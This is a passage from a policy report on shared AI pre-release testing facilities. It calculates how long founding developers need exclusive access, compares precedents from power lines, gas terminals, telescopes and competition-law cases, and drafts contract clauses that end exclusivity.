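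The remaining possible reason for exclusivity is to reward founders for their investment. Exclusivity brings in no money and delays buy-in fees from later members. It benefits founders only if their own tests run sooner or their rivals' tests run later. Priority access already provides most of the first benefit. The second comes from harming rivals, which would normally be a reason to refuse exclusivity. But if nobody will build the facility without a period of exclusivity, a short one may be better than no facility.

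### How long a period founders need

A founder will invest if it expects to get back at least what it puts in. The shortest exclusive period that achieves this is

T = (C − S − R − G) ÷ X

where C is the founders' outlay, S is the value to them of ordinary shared use over the facility's life, R is the repayments they expect from later users, G is any grant and X is the extra value of exclusivity per year. If the result is zero or less, they need no exclusivity.

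This example assumes that shared use is worth $2 million a year to each of the three founders after running costs, or $36 million in total over six years, and that exclusivity is worth an extra $5.5 million a year to the three together. At the $3 million a year for shared use assumed in some earlier examples, the founders would need no exclusive period. They spend $60 million and expect the $13 million in repayments from D and E calculated earlier.

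| Case | Shortfall | Exclusive period needed |
|---|---|---|
| Repayments but no grant | $11 million | 2 years |
| No repayments and no grant | $24 million | About 4.4 years |
| Repayments and an $11 million grant | Nothing | None |
| An even chance of receiving the repayments | $17.5 million | About 3.2 years |
| Repayments, but shared use worth only $30 million | $17 million | About 3.1 years |

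A good repayment rule therefore more than halves the time founders need to keep others out. But the repayments also depend on how long the exclusive period lasts. The $13 million assumes that D joins after year 2, just as exclusivity ends. A third exclusive year would be worth $5.5 million to the founders but would cut D's fee by $2.5 million, leaving them a net gain of $3 million. D will also join only if it values access at $2.25 million a year or more, slightly above what the founders get from shared use.

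The grant would reduce the founders' need for exclusivity by less than the table suggests if they adopt the earlier draft clause that stops them from charging later users for costs a grant covered. An $11 million grant would then reduce the repayments to about $10.6 million, and the founders would still need about five months of exclusivity. A grant of about $14 million would remove that need.

The test also leaves out interest, which could change the answer more than any of these adjustments. At the 7% a year used earlier for the cost of capital, six years of shared use are worth $28.6 million on opening day instead of $36 million. Exclusivity for all six years would add $26.2 million. The total is about $5 million less than the founders spend, and a shorter period with repayments would leave a larger shortfall. Founders with that cost of capital would need other funding, however long they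 kept others out.

Another weakness of the test is that it gives a longer period when exclusivity is less valuable. If exclusivity were worth only $1 million a year, the founders would need 11 years of it to cover an $11 million shortfall, but the facility lasts only six. A long period should be a signal to look for a grant. The test also ignores everyone outside the facility. Two exclusive years are worth $11 million to the founders. If the tests that go unrun in that time would have been worth more than that to other developers and the public, it would be better to pay the founders $11 million to open the facility immediately.

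Priority access alone may close the gap. Over six years, it would have to be worth about $1.8 million a year more to the founders than ordinary shared use, which is a third of the assumed value of exclusivity. That seems quite likely for a developer whose releases come at about the same time as its rivals'. Founders should therefore count priority access as part of the value of shared use before they ask for anything stronger.

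Founders also have a reason to exaggerate, because only they know what shared use is worth to them. An outside accountant could check their spending, grants and repayment schedule, but could do little more than question the other two figures. A government asked to approve an exclusive period could offer the founders a choice between two years of exclusivity and a grant of, say, $8 million. If they took the grant, exclusivity was probably worth less to them than they had claimed.

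### Time limits in other fields

Owners of power lines, gas terminals and space telescopes have argued that they need a protected period, and regulators or funders have had to decide how long it should last.

| Asset | What the owner or builder gets | Usual length | What others can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US generator connection lines | A presumption that it plans to use spare capacity | Five years | Challenge the presumption, or pay to expand the line |
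| New EU gas terminals | Freedom from the normal access and price rules | 20 to 25 years in recent German cases | Book capacity on terms that do not discriminate |
| Space telescopes | Guaranteed observing time, and private use of data | About three years for builders' time, 6 to 12 months for data | Compete for the remaining time, and use all data later |

#### Power lines

A company that builds a wind farm in stages often lays one line to the grid, big enough for all of them. Until 2015, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) required the owner to offer spare capacity to others unless it could justify its planned use. Owners petitioned for priority with evidence of their plans and progress, much of it confidential, and nearly always won. FERC's *Open Access and Priority Rights on Interconnection Customer's Interconnection Facilities* (2015), known as Order 807, replaced these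 petitions for the first five years with a presumption that the owner has definite plans for the capacity. An outsider can rebut the presumption with strong evidence.

The industry asked FERC for more than five years. One solar trade group wanted seven, saying that the dozen largest solar projects then expected by 2016 had taken a median of nearly six years from development to operation. Wind developers who build in three or four stages wanted ten. FERC kept the period at five years and called it a balance of interests, but did not calculate what investors needed. It did move the start of the period from the day an owner energises the line to the day the line first carries power for sale, because some owners energise their lines early to supply the construction site.

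Opponents' stronger objection was that an outsider cannot prove that an owner has no plans when the owner holds all the evidence. Two groups representing public power companies and other grid users also argued that owners could block competitors for long periods, but FERC turned them down again on rehearing, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Denies Rehearing and Grants Clarification of Order No. 807* (2015). A test facility can avoid the evidence problem because the operator already has the booking records. It can put the burden on founders to show what they will use, and have an accountant check any plans too sensitive to share.

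Five years would be far too long for the illustrative facility, which lasts only six. If a power line lasts 40 years, five years is an eighth of its life, and an eighth of the facility's life is nine months. Even after the presumption ends, the line's owner can keep capacity by showing plans and progress. Founders of an AI facility will always have plans to test more models, so their exclusive right needs to end on a fixed date, regardless of their plans.

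FERC's treatment of expansion is worth copying. It had also proposed presuming that owners should not have to enlarge their lines during the five years, but dropped the idea because an outsider willing to pay all the costs would do the owner little harm. Similarly, D could add 50 accelerators of its own during the founders' exclusive period if the building had the space and power. At the illustrative price of $50,000 each, including servers and networking, D would pay $2.5 million.

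#### Gas terminals

EU law normally requires gas companies to open their infrastructure to others without discrimination. The European Commission's *Access to infrastructure, exemptions and derogations* explains that major new projects may be exempt if they are too risky to go ahead under the usual rules. This resembles the test above because an investor that would build anyway does not qualify. The investment must also strengthen competition and security of supply.

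The exemptions last a long time. Germany's regulator exempted a planned terminal at Stade, which could handle about 19% of the country's gas consumption, from the access rules for 25 years from the start of operations. But the owners must still give others a chance to use it. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 19.8.2022 on the exemption of Hanseatic Energy Hub GmbH* (2022) requires them to allocate long-term capacity openly and without discrimination. They must also keep at least 10% of yearly capacity for short-term bookings, and customers with no long-term booking get the first chance to buy it. The owners mainly gain more freedom over prices and long contracts, so the 25 years are not a precedent for exclusive reservation.

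At the illustrative facility, 10% of yearly capacity would be 876,000 accelerator-hours, enough for four pre-release tests of 201,600 hours each, with some left over for small developers. That share would matter most during the exclusive period, when outsiders would otherwise have no access. The Stade owners may also charge up to 10% more for long-term bookings made after the first round, which rewards customers for committing early without excluding anyone.

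Regulators also limit what an exemption covers. At another German terminal, the Bundesnetzagentur, the national regulator, granted a 20-year exemption but excluded any capacity the owner adds later through a significant expansion. At the Greek terminal of Alexandroupolis, the exemption covers only the capacity that customers had booked, according to a European Commission state-aid decision. Both kinds of limit could stop founders who replace their chips after three years from claiming a new exclusive period for the replacements.

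The developer of an exempt gas project must invite all potential users to say what capacity they want before anyone, including the owner, reserves any. Founders of a test facility could run the same kind of survey in a few weeks, and it might bring in a fourth founder who would make exclusivity unnecessary. The Commission's approval of a gas exemption lapses if construction has not begun within two years or the project is not running within five, unless the delay was beyond the owner's control. The EU has since replaced the directive behind the Stade exemption, according to EUR-Lex, so the developer of a new gas project would need to check the current conditions.

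#### Telescopes

Space agencies give observing time to the scientists who build a telescope's instruments, as a reward for their work. On the James Webb Space Telescope, the builders' teams and a few other scientists received about 16% of the time in the first three yearly rounds, and everyone else competed for nearly all the rest. Most astronomers who win time on Webb can also keep their data private for a year, so that nobody else publishes their discoveries first. After that, anyone can use the data. Hubble's managers cut that telescope's usual private period from a year to six months.

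The same share of the illustrative cluster would give founders about 1.4 million accelerator-hours a year for half the facility's life, enough for roughly seven large pre-release tests each year. Founders would get something definite in return for building the facility, and most of the machines would still be left to others. This arrangement is a better model than the power lines for a facility that many developers want to use at once.

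Astronomers also separate the use of a telescope from the use of its data. A founder that develops a new test at the facility could keep the test private for six months while others use the same accelerators. US pesticide law similarly gives the first company exclusive use of its data for a period, after which others can pay to use it. The private period should not cover a finding that a model is dangerous. Other people may need to act on that finding, whereas withholding telescope data for a year does not affect safety.

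### When the law compels access

A developer may turn to competition law if the founders refuse it access. Courts rarely order a company to share what it has built, but they are less reluctant when rivals own the facility together.

The leading American example is *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912). A group of railroads controlled the bridges, ferries and freight yards at St Louis, and no railroad could in practice cross or serve the city without using them. A newcomer could join the group only if every existing owner agreed. The Supreme Court told the group to admit any railroad to joint ownership on an equal footing, and to serve railroads that did not want to be owners on reasonable terms. If the owners did not agree to this, the government could seek to break up the group.

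*Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) shows how much harder it is to force one company to share. A New York law firm that was an AT&T customer sued Verizon under competition law, alleging that it gave competing phone companies poor access to its local network. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, warning that forced sharing can discourage investment and that judges are badly placed to set prices and terms. It added that a claim for access to an essential facility serves no purpose where a regulator can already order access, as telephone regulators could.

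In the same judgment, the court distinguished Terminal Railroad and the Associated Press case because competitors had acted together in both. Joint action is more dangerous to competition, and the remedy is simpler, since a court can order the group to admit the outsider on the terms it gives its members. Three founders who write a common rule against newcomers look much more like the railroads than Verizon. But exclusion from a joint venture is not automatically illegal, and a developer that could easily test elsewhere would have a weak case.

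European law starts from a strict rule too. In the *Bronner* case of 1998, the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to pay a larger rival to deliver its papers to readers' homes, and the rival refused. Dirkzwager's *Platforms of dominant companies and mandatory interoperability* lists the EU Court of Justice's three conditions for treating such a refusal as an abuse. The refusal must be likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking for access, it must have no objective justification, and access must be indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute. The small publisher's claim failed because it could use the post, shops and kiosks instead.

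To gain access to its rival's delivery network, the publisher would also have had to show that a second network was not viable even for a publisher with a circulation like its rival's. Being too small to run its own network was not enough. Under the same test, a small AI developer could not get into the illustrative facility merely by showing that it does not have $60 million.

The court relaxed the rule in 2025 in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Google had refused to make the energy company Enel's app for finding charging stations work with the system, and the Italian competition authority fined Google more than €102 million. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) held that a dominant company's refusal can be an abuse even if access is not indispensable, provided that the company developed the platform for others to use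 as well as itself and access would make the other company's app more attractive. Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) explains that this distinguished Google's platform from a delivery network that a publisher built for its own papers. Italy's highest administrative court then upheld the authority's decision, according to Conventus Law's *The Administrative Court of Appeal Has Confirmed the AGCM's Decision*.

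Google could still have refused if access would have compromised the platform's security or been technically impossible. Otherwise, it had to develop what Enel needed within a reasonable time, for an appropriate payment if the circumstances justified one. The parties setting the payment must consider the actual cost and the platform owner's right to an appropriate benefit. A buy-in fee based on unrecovered cost fits this description well.

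The judgment gives founders an awkward incentive to build a site only for themselves, because such a site gets the protection of *Bronner* and one with a published price list for later users may not. But the judgment concerned one dominant company and a digital platform, and no court appears to have applied it to a physical test site owned by several AI developers. A site with many competitors would also not be dominant.

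### If a law makes the facility necessary

No current law requires a developer to use one particular test site, but a regulator could later bar the release of any frontier model until an approved site has tested it. If the illustrative facility were the only approved site and the founders still had a year of exclusivity, D could not release a frontier model during that year, while the founders could.

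D's case would then be strong on both sides of the Atlantic. In the United States, D would resemble a railroad that could not reach St Louis, and a court could order the founders to admit D under their published fee schedule. The case would be harder if one developer owned the site alone, and *Trinko* might defeat the case if the regulator had power to order access. D would then have to ask the regulator, which could well be faster than suing.

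In the EU, D could argue that access was indispensable because D had no legal substitute for the facility. The founders would reply that D could build another site and have it approved. If the regulator would approve a second site within a reasonable time, that reply might succeed under *Bronner*, even against a small developer. The reply would matter much less under the Android Auto judgment, since the founders built the facility with later users in mind.

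The founders' best defence in either place would be security. They might have good reason to keep D's staff away from machines that hold the founders' weights, or to make D wait while staff wiped a room. Those are reasons to give D separate machines and a later slot, but they would rarely justify refusing D altogether, particularly if the site already kept three competing founders apart.

A lawsuit would probably come too late to help D anyway. Enel launched its app in 2018, and the EU court ruled in February 2025, more than six years later. That is longer than the facility's planned life. A legislature that makes testing at an approved site compulsory should therefore include a duty to admit developers in the same law, and a regulator could make open access a condition of approval. Founders can write the same duty into their contract before any such law exists.

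### Draft end conditions

These clauses follow the six drafted earlier for repayments, and use the same assumed figures.

7. *Scope.* The founders may reserve exclusively only the accelerator-hours listed in Schedule C, which may not exceed 90% of the total in any month. The operator shall offer the remaining hours first to eligible users that are not founders. Equipment that the Facility adds or replaces after opening carries no exclusive right.

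8. *Fixed date.* Exclusive reservation ends two years after the Facility first tests a founder's model.

9. *Cost recovered.* The Facility shall keep a shortfall account, which opens at $11 million. The account falls by $5.5 million a year in equal monthly steps. It also falls by any payment that the founders receive for ending exclusivity early, and by any grant towards the building, less the repayments that the grant removes. Exclusive reservation ends when the account reaches zero.

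10. *Low use.* Exclusive reservation ends if, in two consecutive quarters after the first six months, the founders use less than half of the hours they have reserved. Only tests that a founder registered with the operator in advance count as use.

11. *Legal necessity.* Exclusive reservation ends on the day that a law or regulator makes testing at the Facility necessary for the release of any developer's model. Testing is necessary if no other approved site can carry it out in reasonable time.

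12. *Effect.* The earliest of these conditions applies. The founders then keep priority access in proportion to their contributions, and nobody may extend the exclusive period without the consent of every eligible developer that has applied to join.

The fixed date is counted from a test rather than the official opening, because founders could otherwise test their own models for months before declaring the site open. E.ON, an energy company that supported a protected period for power lines, warned in comments to FERC that owners might similarly delay energising a line if the period began only then. Without extra money, the account in clause 9 also reaches zero after two years. The account matters if a public fund offers the founders $5.5 million after the first year, which would clear the balance and let D join a year earlier.

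The low-use condition may end exclusivity first. If the three developers in the levy example were the founders, they would release nine new models a year, and testing them at 201,600 accelerator-hours each would take about 21% of the cluster's yearly capacity. Founders that had reserved 90% would fail the condition after a year, as soon as the operator could apply it. To pass, they could reserve at most about 41%. Exclusive use of that smaller share is presumably worth less than $5.5 million a year to them, so they should redo the calculation before they sign, and perhaps ask for a grant or a premium instead.

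US electricity regulation has a comparable remedy for unused reserved capacity. Grid operators used to assume that each power plant would run at full capacity all the time, although most solar plants produce nothing at night. FERC's Order 845 requires operators to let new projects use the spare capacity, according to projectfinance.law's *Big changes in how new power projects connect to the grid*. At a test facility, the main difficulty is that founders could run pointless jobs to keep their use above half. Advance registration makes this harder, and an operator could also ask for a short report on each registered test.

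Founders will probably resist clause 11 most, since they cannot control when a legislature acts. Without it, they would have a reason to lobby for a law that made their site compulsory while competitors were still shut out. D's payment would also offset part of what the clause costs them. If such a law took effect after one year, the founders would lose a year of exclusivity worth $5.5 million, but D would join a year earlier and pay $12.5 million instead of $10 million. The net loss would be $3 million, or $1 million for each founder, before counting any other developers the law brought in.
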